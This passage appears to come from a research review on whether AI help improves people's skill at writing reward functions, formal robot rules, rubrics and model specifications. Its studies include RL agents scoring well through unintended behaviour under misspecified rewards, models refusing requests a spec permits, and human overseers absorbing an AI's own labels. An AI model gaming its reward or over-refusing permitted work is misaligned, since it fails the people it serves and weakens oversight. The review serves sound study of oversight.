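The logic-puzzle trial by Wu and colleagues shows how large this error can be. They used people's performance during practice to predict how well they would do alone afterwards. For people who had requested AI help, the predictions were too high by 0.22 correctly placed objects per minute, or about 6% of what they actually achieved. For people who had not, the predictions were 0.15 too low. The overestimate came from the researchers' statistical model and does not show that the participants misjudged themselves. But a manager who judges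 staff by their aided work could easily make the same mistake, as could the staff themselves.

In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) randomly assigned 85 students and recent graduates to one of four chatbots. The standard one gave full answers, one asked users to explain the answer back, one challenged them with counterarguments, and one gave hints. Participants used their chatbot to learn about an academic concept and to solve a puzzle about weighing coins. After each task, they rated their own understanding and answered a question that a researcher marked.

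Users of the standard chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5 but averaged 1.90 out of 3 on the marked question. Those who had to explain the answer back rated theirs lower, at 4.32, but scored 2.36. The difference in marks was not quite significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On the puzzle, users of the standard chatbot averaged 1.40 out of 4, and the group with hints did significantly better (d = 1.14).

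A rating out of 5 and a mark out of 3 measure different things, so we can't use them to work out exactly how overconfident anyone was. The study also had no group without AI, and people may overrate their understanding after reading a textbook too. The three alternative chatbots offered quizzes and summaries that the standard one lacked, which may account for some of their advantage. Still, the study gives some reason to have people explain a point in their own words. For example, a manager may discover that they don't know what "urgent" means if they have to define it before seeing a suggested definition.

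### Why satisfaction surveys can't settle the question

In the same experiment, puzzle scores differed significantly between the four chatbots, but ratings of trust and user experience did not. With about 21 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate difference in satisfaction. Still, a company choosing between these chatbots by surveying users would have had no clear reason to prefer the one with hints.

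People can have good reasons to be satisfied with a tool even if they learn nothing from it. It may save time, catch embarrassing mistakes or make a dull task more pleasant. In the invented example of the three writers, Anna and Boris could both truthfully say that the tool helps them write better specifications, though only Boris has become better at writing them without it.

Asking people what they have learned doesn't solve the problem, because they may not have used the skill without AI for months. They can also mistake ease for progress, like the keyboard trainees who preferred the schedules that taught them least. Confidence is also an unreliable guide. Yao cites experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026) in which people accepted AI suggestions with little scrutiny and felt more confident, even after the AI had made mistakes.

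Surveys can miss large changes in behaviour. Rismanchian and colleagues cite surveys in which high-school students reported about as much cheating after ChatGPT's release as before, but in the ALEKS records, high-school students' relative time on word problems fell by almost a third. Both findings could be true, because the surveys and the records cover different students and using AI to practise isn't always cheating. But in an earlier study of 70 undergraduates by some of the same researchers, more than half of those whose work showed clear signs of AI use denied using it.

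Surveys are still useful for finding out whether people understand a tool's comments or why they ignore them. Researchers could also use surveys to measure how well people know their own skill, by asking for predictions that can be checked. For example, after a few months with a wording checker, managers could predict how many faults an expert would find in the next instruction they wrote without it, and then write that instruction. A manager who predicted four faults when the expert found ten would learn that she had overestimated her unaided skill, which she couldn't have seen from documents she finished with the checker's help.

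## People who write reward functions and formal specifications for machines

Some specifications go to a machine that can't ask what the author meant, whereas a new employee who reads "escalate urgent emails quickly" can ask a colleague. In reinforcement learning, an AI system called an agent learns by trial and error, and a reward function takes the place of instructions by giving the agent's behaviour a numerical score. The agent learns whatever behaviour scores highest, even if nobody wanted it.

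Writing a reward function is a very strict form of specification. It's also convenient to study, because researchers can train an agent on the function a person wrote and see what the agent does.

### How experts do without help

Most practitioners design a reward function by picking some numbers, training an agent, watching how it behaves and changing the numbers. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts, and 92% had designed their latest reward function this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports the same of all eight self-driving publications whose authors described their process. Of the ten papers it examined closely, only one thoroughly described its reward function and the related settings.

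Booth and colleagues then tested 30 experts on Hungry Thirsty, a game on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it can't eat while it is thirsty, and it may become thirsty at any step. The experts chose the learning algorithm and its settings, and wrote a reward function with only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Even so, 53% wrote a reward function that failed to encode the task, meaning the behaviour with the highest total reward was not what they intended.

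Booth and colleagues traced some of these errors to the experts judging how good each situation was by itself, whereas the agent adds up its rewards over time. Suppose an expert gives 5 points for any step without hunger, 3 for a step when the agent is hungry but not thirsty, and −5 for a step when it is both. The order looks sensible, but an agent can score higher by never eating. Even the best agent avoids hunger on only about 96 of 200 steps on average, because it has to keep walking between the food and the water. If it is thirsty on half of the other 104 steps, it collects 96 × 5 + 52 × 3 − 52 × 5 = 376 points. An agent that stands by the water and drinks, and is thirsty on a tenth of its steps, collects 180 × 3 − 20 × 5 = 440 points.

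The experts also overfitted 68% of their reward functions, meaning that the functions suited the expert's own choice of algorithm or settings at the expense of others. When Booth and colleagues ranked thousands of reward functions by how well the resulting agents did, changing the algorithm or settings produced a largely unrelated ranking. Someone who edits a document until it passes one particular checker runs a similar risk.

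Designers get plenty of feedback from trial and error, since they can see how each new agent behaves with the current numbers. Yet most of these experts evidently hadn't learned from it how to get four numbers right. One reason may be that designers can tell from a badly behaved agent that something is wrong, but not which number is responsible. Beginning programmers similarly learned little from very poor prompts.

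### A score for agreement with a person's rankings

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a way to check a reward function before training anything. A person ranks several trajectories, which are records of what an agent did from start to finish. The reward function ranks the same trajectories by their total reward. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

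σ = (*P* − *Q*) / √((*P* + *Q* + *X₀*)(*P* + *Q* + *Y₀*))

Here *P* is the number of pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings, and *Q* is the number that appear in opposite orders. *X₀* counts pairs that tie only under the reward function, and *Y₀* counts pairs that tie only in the person's ranking. The coefficient runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Without ties, it is (*P* − *Q*)/(*P* + *Q*).

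Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. A safe trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A person ranks these three outcomes along with a trip that has a 10% risk of a crash. The average reward for the risky trip is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

| Outcome, in the person's order | Reward if a crash earns −50 | Reward if a crash earns −150 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe trip | 10 | 10 |
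| Staying parked | 0 | 0 |
| Trip with a 10% crash risk | 4 | −6 |
| Crash | −50 | −150 |

With a crash reward of −50, the reward function ranks the gamble above staying parked, although the person prefers to stay parked. The four outcomes form six pairs, and the function and the person rank the other five pairs the same way, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Lowering the crash reward to −150 puts the gamble below staying parked and raises the coefficient to 1.

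A reward function can have a perfect coefficient and still be wrong. With a crash penalty of −150, a trip with a 5% crash risk averages 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 150 = 2, so the agent would take that risk, or any risk below 6.25%, rather than stay parked. Most people would find a 5% risk unacceptable, but the coefficient stays at 1 because nobody ranked a trip with that risk, and the missing comparison is equivalent to an omission error.

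The coefficient is a reference-based critique that uses a person's own judgement as the reference instead of an expert's list of requirements. It can therefore detect a mismatch between what people write and what they want, which hardly any of the tools so far could do. Harmless changes such as doubling every reward don't affect it, because they leave the ranking the same. But it gives only a number, so a designer with a score of 0.67 still has to find the fault.

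In Hungry Thirsty, ranking 12 trajectories was enough for a reasonable estimate. The resulting coefficients had an average correlation of 0.83 with those from 1,200 trajectories. Muslimani and colleagues chose the 12 to include poor, middling and good behaviour, and they warn that trajectories that are too similar may hide a misalignment elsewhere.

### What practitioners did with the score

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for a task called Hungry Thirsty. Everyone could see an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. The researchers had generated this ranking from the number of steps without hunger. For some choices, participants also saw a coefficient measuring how closely each reward function's ranking matched the expert's. They chose the reward function that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% of the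 time with it, and 95% of the time with both the coefficient and a chart of where the rankings differed.

The choices should have been easy for people who could read reward functions well. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained with the better function avoided hunger on about 30 to 52 steps on average, while agents trained with the worse one did so on fewer than two. But without the coefficient, 55% of participants did no better than chance. Three participants made every choice correctly without it, so some people have the skill.

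But a participant could pick the larger coefficient without reading either function, so the high success rates mainly show that the coefficient is a good guide, not that people understood more. Most participants felt that the coefficient improved their understanding of the reward functions, but Muslimani and colleagues did not test whether it did. Participants also chose in about half the time with the coefficient alone, though that difference wasn't significant and doesn't include the time an expert would need to make the ranking.

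In a second study, reported in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), eleven practitioners set the reward weights themselves. They tuned eight weights for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. The weights reward or penalize things like approaching the landing pad, using the engines and crashing. One of the researchers, serving as the expert, had picked the better video clip from each of 148 pairs, and participants saw 15 of these pairs.

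Six people were randomly assigned to see the coefficient after every change, and five to a comparison group that did not see it. Both groups could see the total reward their weights gave each clip, so the comparison group could have worked out how often they agreed with the expert. Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the coefficient and 20% of the time in the comparison group.

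| | Final coefficient, person by person | Landings on the pad, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| With the coefficient | 0.75, 0.62, 0.42, 0.73, 0.76, 0.81 | 60%, 100%, 0%, 17%, 100%, 99% |
| Without it | 0.68, 0.61, 0.24, 0.41, 0.64 | 0%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 99% |

The 20% comes from one person whose agents nearly always landed and four whose agents never did. The difference between the groups was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), but a two-sided test would give about 0.08. The benefit may well be real, but it's hard to say from 11 people how large it is.

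The coefficient was also only a rough guide to landing. One person's agents always landed with a coefficient of 0.62, while another's never landed with 0.68. The person with 0.73 gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. This reward states the goal clearly, but an agent that hardly ever lands by luck has little to learn from. People who write instructions for other people rarely have to choose between stating the goal faithfully and making it learnable, but *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes this trade-off as a central difficulty of reward design.

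Three of the five people whose agents never landed had made basic errors in their weights, probably by mixing up plus and minus signs. One had rewarded crashing, and two had rewarded moving away from the pad. One of the three had the coefficient, but its value of 0.42 indicated a problem without showing where it was. A simple linter that checked for a penalty for crashing and a reward for approaching the pad would have caught all three errors.

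Neither study tested people afterwards without the coefficient. In the 2025 study, each person worked both with and without it, so if the order varied, the data might show whether people chose better unaided after using it. Muslimani and colleagues don't report that comparison. We don't yet know whether the participants learned nothing from the coefficient, as Anna did from her tool, or learned some of what it checks, as Boris did.

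A useful follow-up would ask the Lunar Lander participants to write a reward function for a different game a week later, with the coefficient turned off. The researchers could then count the wrong signs in these functions and compare the agents trained on them. They would also learn more about specification if participants ranked the behaviour themselves, because in both studies somebody else had decided which behaviour was good.

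### Taking the person out of the tuning

People who had the coefficient adjusted their Lunar Lander weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for those without it. Muslimani and colleagues concluded that tuning by hand was still too laborious, so they had a computer learn the weights, an approach that replaces part of the skill by design.

The ordinary coefficient changes only when a pair of trajectories switches places, so it gives a computer no clue about which way to adjust a weight. Soft-TAC, their smoother version, averages the following quantity over all the pairs:

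*y* × tanh(α(*G₁* − *G₂*))

*G₁* and *G₂* are the total rewards of the two trajectories, and *y* is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if they preferred the second. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, so a pair in the right order by a wide margin adds almost 1, while a pair in the wrong order by a tiny margin adds slightly less than 0. A small change to the weights now changes Soft-TAC slightly, so the computer can adjust the weights step by step to increase it. As α grows, Soft-TAC approaches the ordinary coefficient.

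From the expert's 148 choices, this method produced weights whose agents landed 70% of the time. That was about as good as the results of people who had the coefficient and significantly better than the results of those who didn't. Agents using the game's own reward function landed 100% of the time, so a carefully written reward function can still do better than one learned this way.

Muslimani and colleagues also used Soft-TAC in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, with preferences for either aggressive or timid driving. For aggressive driving, it learned a large reward for overtaking and almost no penalty for collisions. The cars left the track and hit opponents more often than cars with the game's default reward, but they didn't finish significantly higher. That result is reasonable if aggression was the only goal, but someone who also wanted to win races would have had to rank the examples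 differently.

The calculator argument works fairly well here. Few people can guess that overtaking should count for 2.7, and nobody loses much by leaving that to software. But Soft-TAC also gives little weight to preferences that strongly contradict the rest of what it has learned. This helps if they are mistakes, as in one of the researchers' examples, where a single wrong label stalled ordinary learning. It could be harmful if the preference is a rare but important exception, such as a case in which the car should stop even though it is losing. The person who supplied that preference might never find out that it had little effect.

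Another approach, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), keeps the hand-written reward function but treats it only as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind. A robot that meets a new kind of terrain should then be cautious, because the designer may never have considered it. This makes omissions less harmful, though it may also give designers less reason to learn to avoid them.

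Language models can now take over more of the process. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares systems in which a model writes reward functions as code, trains agents on them and revises the code based on the results. In one run on a robot that had to press a button, the model wrote eight versions. The agent trained on the best version succeeded 89% of the time, while the agent trained on the worst never succeeded. The model then revised the best version. Rewards from such systems typically perform far better than human-written ones. The systems do the trial and error that Booth's experts did by hand, which leaves people to describe the task and check the result.

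### Checking the rules for a robot

Checking would be easier if people could read a machine's specification and tell what it allows. Researchers often recommend temporal logic for this purpose. It is a formal language for rules about time, with operators that mean "at every moment in this period" and "at some moment in this period".

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people can read such rules, using a version called signal temporal logic (STL). They showed 62 people maps of a capture-the-flag game, along with rules for a robot, and asked whether every route that obeyed the rules would win. Suppose the rules tell the robot to reach a goal within 30 steps and to keep away from opponents from step 5 onwards. An opponent near the start could still catch the robot at step 3, so the rules don't guarantee a win. In Lahiri's terms, these rules are incomplete because they accept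 a wrong result.

Participants judged 45% of the cases correctly. They had three options (the rules guarantee a win, they allow a loss, or no route can satisfy them), so random guessing would give about 33%. Translating the formulas into English made no significant difference. People tended to approve both good and bad rules, and they misjudged most of the cases where the rules allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning route and stopped when they found it.

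Experience helped a little. But the 13 people who knew formal methods were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so their confidence wouldn't help in deciding which rules to check again.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve on this in a follow-up, also titled *STL*. Before approving a set of rules, people in two of their three groups had to draw three routes that obeyed the rules and won. Before rejecting the rules, they had to draw one that obeyed them and lost. In one of these groups, software checked whether each route obeyed the rules.

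| | Correct judgements | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No exercise | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Exercise | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Exercise with automated feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The accuracies did not differ significantly. They also can't be compared directly with the earlier 45%, because people now had only two options and would get half of the cases right by guessing.

The groups were too small to rule out a useful benefit. The 95% interval for the difference between the feedback group and the group without the exercise runs from roughly −6 to 16 percentage points. Hurley and colleagues also excluded eight people who gave up, four from the group without the exercise and only one from the feedback group. If the people who gave up were the weakest, excluding them made the group without the exercise look better than it was.

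This test was also aided. People in the feedback group had the exercise and the feedback during the questions that counted, so the 67% is aided performance. The result suggests that the feedback didn't help much even while it was available, but it doesn't show what people would have learned over several sessions.

The exercise may have directed attention to the wrong routes. Three winning routes can't rule out a losing one, which would prove the rules faulty. The software could confirm that a route obeyed the rules, but it couldn't prompt anyone to look for a worse one. One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught. Students need the same habit to do well with Examplar, the tool in which they write examples to expose wrong programs. A better exercise might require people to search seriously for a losing route in every case, including those they are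 inclined to approve.

Writing the rules may be harder than reading them. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied students and researchers who used linear temporal logic, a related language, and found that translating English into formulas was the most common source of errors. Part of the difficulty is deciding what the English means. Given "if A ever happens, B must always be true", the writer has to choose whether B must be true from the beginning or only after A. Greenman and colleagues began their research after a roboticist made a mistake in a short introduction to the logic and nobody in the audience pointed it out during the talk.

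### What is left for the person

Even when a driving system learns the weights, someone has to decide what they apply to, such as collisions, journey time and passenger comfort. If the system doesn't measure comfort, it may never learn to brake gently, however many journeys a person ranks.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) offers a guided workflow for this step. People list their objectives and ask why each one matters until they reach something they care about for its own sake. "Avoid traffic", for example, becomes "minimise time". They then choose a measure for each objective, such as trip time in seconds. These questions resemble the ROPE tutor's hints about missing requirements, but the answers don't come from an expert's list.

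People can easily choose the wrong measurement. Shi and Knox suggest measuring collisions by the car's peak acceleration, or by how abruptly its acceleration changes. These would clearly register a violent crash but might miss a car rolling slowly into a pedestrian. They advise using several measurements when one is easy to game, but a person still has to think of cases like the slow collision.

The system then learns the weights by asking the person which of two outcomes they prefer. In the earlier example, suppose a safe trip is worth 10 and the penalty for a crash is between 0 and 1,000. A person who would rather stay parked than accept a 2% crash risk implies a penalty above 490, so one answer rules out almost half of the range. Ten such questions would narrow it to about one point. With more weights, the system needs more questions, but each one can still rule out a large share of the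 possibilities.

This is an efficient way to find the weights, but it makes every answer important. The system never asks a question that earlier answers have settled, so the answers can't conflict. Shi and Knox consider this an advantage, but it also prevents the system from discovering that someone would answer differently on another day. A tool meant to teach people about their own preferences should probably repeat some questions and show them any contradictions. Shi and Knox did not test the workflow with users, so we don't know whether it helps people state objectives, either while they use it or later without it.

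People can also rank only what they notice. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched videos of trained robots and rated whether each had completed its task and whether it had done so naturally. Their ratings agreed more closely on completion (a correlation of 0.83) than on naturalness (0.54). The completion ratings followed the benchmark scores closely in simple manipulation tasks, but the correlation was only 0.36 in tasks where robots assisted patients. One robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch while pressing hard enough at one point to cause severe pain. Force is hard to see in a video, so someone ranking clips could easily prefer that robot to a gentle but clumsy one.

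The benchmarks' own reward functions had gaps too. On humanoid robot walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reward, and the raters considered all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, but the researchers could also earn a similar reward with a robot that hopped while facing backwards, which most people wouldn't call walking.

Software can help by finding situations that the designer forgot. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) presents a tool that looks for environments in which the current reward function might lead to bad behaviour. Some of the most useful ones looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, where the self-driving car crashed. The designer still has to revise the reward function, which should be good for learning. But the researchers tested the tool with simulated designers whose wishes were fixed in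 advance, so it is unknown whether real designers would learn to anticipate such cases themselves.

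## People who write the criteria for judging AI output

A reward function has to produce a number, but people can also judge an AI system by criteria in plain English. A rubric is a list of such criteria, often with a description of good and poor work for each. A model specification is a longer document in which a company states how its model should behave. Nobody has time to read every output, so a language model, called an AI judge, often scores them against the written criteria.

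The support manager might write a rubric that requires the agent's replies to customers to answer the question, promise no refund and stay polite. This rubric has familiar faults, because "polite" is vague and nothing in it covers passwords. Software can now criticise a rubric like this or write all of it.

### Criteria that change during grading

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that helps people write checks for a model's output. GPT-4 reads the user's prompt and suggests criteria, which the user can edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion. Meanwhile, the user marks some outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with those marks.

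Nine practitioners tried it on a program that picked well-known people and things out of tweets. Their criteria kept changing as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call "criteria drift". One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it". Some wanted to add a criterion when they met a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted one they already had. Two people first required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most were.

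When people add a criterion after seeing a new error, they seem to be learning what they want. Relaxing a criterion from "every" to "most" is harder to interpret. The original rule may have been stricter than these people needed, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could manage. In the second case, the model's limits would have shaped their criteria even though it gave no advice.

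Participants also meant different things by the same words. Two had a rule against hashtags, but one wanted the program to ignore "#Nike" entirely, while the other wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both a check for the symbol, which suited only the second participant. The first had worked out the stricter rule only after grading several outputs.

Two participants graded some outputs before reading any suggestions, and both found that this helped them work out their criteria. Another wished EvalGen had made everyone look at 20 outputs first. But the study had no comparison group, and no participant later wrote criteria for a new task without EvalGen. The participants learned something about tweets, but they may not have become better at writing criteria.

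Disagreeing with an AI judge can have a similar effect. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts compared their opinions of a chatbot's answers with an AI judge's scores. Where the two differed, they tried to clarify the wording of their criteria, adjust the scales and add guidance. This was an observational study of one project, and it also didn't test the experts later without the judge.

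Drift also makes improvement harder to measure, because higher marks may come from a more lenient marker. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), researchers tuned a system for generating research ideas to one wave of human ratings, then corrected for changes in the raters' standards before comparing its later ideas with the earlier ones. A long study of critique tools would need a similar correction.

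### Rubrics written with AI help

Teachers have written rubrics for much longer than AI developers have. *AI-Generated Rubric Interfaces* (Riahi, Patukale and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in which 25 American school teachers wrote a rubric by hand for a programming task, then generated one with an AI tool and compared the two. They thought the AI drafts made vague criteria clearer, but the language was often generic or wrong for the age group, and the drafts needed a lot of editing. Some worried that relying on the tool would weaken their skill at designing assessments. Others expected experienced teachers to correct the drafts and novices to copy them.

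These are opinions, and the workshop didn't test anybody's skill. Every teacher had already written one rubric without AI, so having them write another without it a few weeks later, along with a comparison group, would have shown whether they had learned anything from the tool.

In *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each wrote two rubrics from scratch, one for social media adverts and one for student speeches. A language model gave each person one of three kinds of feedback. The simplest was an overall score with a general comment. A second group saw separate scores for things like how clearly the rubric's levels differed. The iRULER group saw those scores and could also ask why a score wasn't higher or request an improved example.

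In a separate experiment, 48 people revised essays with the same three kinds of feedback. They revised one essay alone, two with the tool and a final one alone. The right-hand column of the table shows how much more they improved the final essay than the first.

| Feedback | Score of rubrics written with the tool | Extra improvement in essays revised alone |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score and comment | 78.4 | 4.2 |
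| Separate scores | 79.7 | 6.3 |
| iRULER | 86.3 | 9.7 |

The rubric scores measure how well participants did with the tool's help, and it's hard to tell how much of the work was their own. iRULER could produce a complete improved rubric that a person adopted with one click. The same model gave the advice and marked the results. Two human experts confirmed its marking of essays but didn't check its marking of rubrics. Bai and colleagues left out an unaided test here because participants were starting from a blank page, but they could have had everyone write one rubric alone before using the tool and another alone afterwards.

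The essay experiment did include an unaided test, and the result is encouraging. People who could ask for explanations improved most, even though iRULER also offered them ready-made revisions. Their advantage over the comment-only group was about the same when a model scored the essays without the rubric, which suggests they hadn't just learned what the marker was looking for. Still, the test came straight after practice, and no group practised without AI. The test also measured how well people applied somebody else's criteria, which is a different skill from writing them.

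*EvalAssist* (2025) describes another tool for defining and refining criteria with AI judges. Its user studies found that people preferred to score outputs one at a time for structured tasks and to compare pairs for subjective ones. This finding is useful for designing the tool but doesn't show whether people's criteria got better.

### Contradictions in a company's rules for its models

Model specifications are long, and their authors can't easily foresee every case in which two principles conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used language models to search for such cases. They drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had models write requests that force a choice between the two. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that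 moving to the cloud will halve IT costs.

Twelve models answered each request. Another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each of the two values, and a wide spread of scores counted as disagreement. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

Zhang and colleagues then compared answers from five OpenAI models with OpenAI's published Model Spec. Three AI judges voted on whether each answer complied. All five answers failed for 1.1% of requests in a random sample, compared with 5.1% of requests where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. If five quite different answers all break the rules, the rules may not allow any answer.

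Some of the examples are contradictions. OpenAI tells its models to assume that users have good intentions, but also to withhold dangerous information. If a request could come from a legitimate researcher, helping may break one rule and refusing the other. Other examples are gaps. When a user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defence, every model refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested safer ways to protect oneself, while others offered no alternative. The judges passed all of these answers, so the specification gave no reason to prefer the more helpful ones.

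The judges' disagreements revealed ambiguity in the criteria. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the model's answer because it contained no false statements, while another rejected it because leaving out established theories made it inaccurate. A rule about factual accuracy needs to specify whether omissions count.

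Not every flagged case is a fault in the document. The models may have learned a clear rule badly, or the judges may have misread it. Zhang and colleagues confirmed the problems by reading examples, which doesn't show what share of the flagged cases were real faults. Some cases may also be matters of choice. The researchers count the models' refusal to write an essay against vaccines as a conflict with OpenAI's rule that no topic is off limits, but an author might well want that exception and would then learn that it needs stating.

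Zhang and colleagues suggest using the disagreements to find terms that need definitions and cases that need examples, but they didn't test whether this helps human authors write better specifications. A trial could give half of a group of authors the conflicting cases for their own document and give the other half the same time to reread theirs. Everyone would then write rules for a different product without help. The result would be worth knowing because, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work, annotators and training algorithms have to settle whatever the principles leave open.

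In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a language model, rather than a person, revise rubrics from three existing benchmarks. Five AI judges applied the rubrics, and the model rewrote the clauses on which they disagreed most. For news summaries, agreement among the judges rose from about 0.58 to 0.65, while rewriting other clauses at random had little effect. But the judges' scores came no closer to human experts' scores. On the other two benchmarks, neither agreement among the judges nor agreement with experts clearly improved. The rewriting apparently removed some ambiguity for the AI judges without bringing the rubric closer to what people valued.

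### Critique for people who judge AI answers

AI can help people who apply criteria, too. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained a model to summarise some aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique was that the kingdom was in a video game. People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. They were also better at finding flaws in summaries that other people had written to mislead them.

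People who saw the model's critiques took most of the flaws they reported directly from them. They performed much better with the critiques, but Saunders and colleagues did not later ask the same people to judge new summaries without them. We don't know whether seeing hundreds of critiques taught people what to look for or made them stop looking for flaws themselves.

Modulo Research, a group that studies how people can supervise AI, found less benefit from simple forms of help. In the first of two studies in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025), 192 people answered difficult two-option questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered alone, then talked to a language model and could change their answer. They knew that the model was usually but not always right.

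Participants got 55% of the questions right alone and 71% after talking to the model. The model by itself got 75%, so they would have done better by copying it. Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. Reading the arguments didn't significantly raise overall accuracy, but in an exploratory analysis, the participants who read them did better on the questions the model got wrong.

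In the second study, people checked GPT-4's answers by searching online, and one group also had guidance from GPT-4 on how to research them. The guidance gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

The first study measured unaided judgement only before people received help, so it can't show whether they became better or worse at judging alone. The second compared people with and without guidance while the guided group still had it, so it can't show this either.

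The task probably explains much of the difference from Saunders and colleagues' result. Anyone can check a critique of a summary by rereading the text, but few people can check a claim about Lojban grammar. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had beaten both the model alone and people alone. They concluded that part of that success probably came from participants who knew things the model didn't. That advantage will shrink as models improve.

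The materials for a proper test already exist. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five collections of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, with errors that experts have marked. Researchers could have people look for the errors with AI critiques for a few weeks, then have them check new solutions without critiques.

### Why independent criteria might matter

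Human criteria are a useful check on AI systems partly because people overlook different things from the system they are judging. Letting software write the criteria could weaken that check, even if it writes better criteria than its user. This worry is separate from the argument that replacement is harmless, which is about whether people still need a skill that software has.

Suppose an agent makes ten kinds of mistake. A rubric written by the same model covers seven of them. The manager, working alone, writes a rubric that covers five, including two that the model's rubric misses. Using both rubrics, the company catches nine kinds of mistake. If the manager replaces their own rubric with the model's, the manager's rubric now covers seven kinds instead of five, but the company catches only seven instead of nine.

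This can happen only if the critic shares blind spots with the system it helps to judge and authors accept the critic's suggestions. People who make this argument usually add that authors can't tell the critic's preferences from their own, so they don't notice what they have lost.

### Whether critics share the system's blind spots

Saunders and colleagues trained one model to both write and critique summaries, and expected the critic to be able to detect any mistake that the summariser could. By the same reasoning, it would probably miss mistakes that the summariser couldn't detect. Its critiques still helped people find flaws in its own summaries, so a model can be a useful critic of its own output.

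An AI critic may not be independent of the model it judges, even if another company made it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had GPT-4, Llama and groups of people label the themes in 200 conversation excerpts about health and vaccines. The two models' labels matched each other better (0.62, where 1 is a perfect match) than they matched people's (0.47 for GPT-4 and 0.44 for Llama).

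Models also tend to leave out criteria that people consider obvious. A walking tour for elderly people, for example, needs rest breaks even if nobody asks for them. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had experts write rubrics for 1,147 pairs of AI answers, working only from the user's request. AI judges picked the better answer 27 percentage points more often with the experts' rubrics than with model-written ones. The benchmark favours difficult cases, such as those where the worse answer is longer or better formatted, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary requests.

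Two other comparisons support this. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports correlations of only 0.33 to 0.55 between scores from model-written and human-written rubrics. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), an AI judge usually gave scores close to people's, but identified only 63% of the good behaviours that most of the people had picked out. A company that checked only the scores would miss this difference. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) cites a warning that agreement between judges doesn't make a rubric valid.

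All of this shows that models and people notice different things, but it doesn't show that a critic misses the mistakes that the system under test makes. Researchers could test this by collecting a system's known mistakes and counting how many appear in rubrics written by the same model, by a different model and by people working alone.

### Whether authors accept suggestions and can tell them apart

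The clearest evidence that people accept suggestions comes from Schroeder and colleagues' main experiment, in which 410 people labelled excerpts, some with a model's suggestions and some without. When people worked alone, their majority labels included 40% of the labels GPT-4 had chosen. With GPT-4's suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%. One rare theme, basing decisions on data, went from four excerpts to 19.

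The researchers then used both sets of human labels to grade GPT-4. It scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, so its score rose because the human labels were closer to its own. The argument predicts the same loss for criteria.

These were paid online workers labelling other people's conversations, though, and they had little reason to resist a plausible suggestion. People who write their own criteria seem more selective. The teachers expected to edit the AI's drafts heavily, and EvalGen's users usually deleted some suggestions and added one or two criteria of their own. But eight of EvalGen's nine users were pleased with how well the suggestions matched what they wanted, and six had asked for suggestions before writing or grading anything, so they had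 no list of their own to compare the suggestions with.

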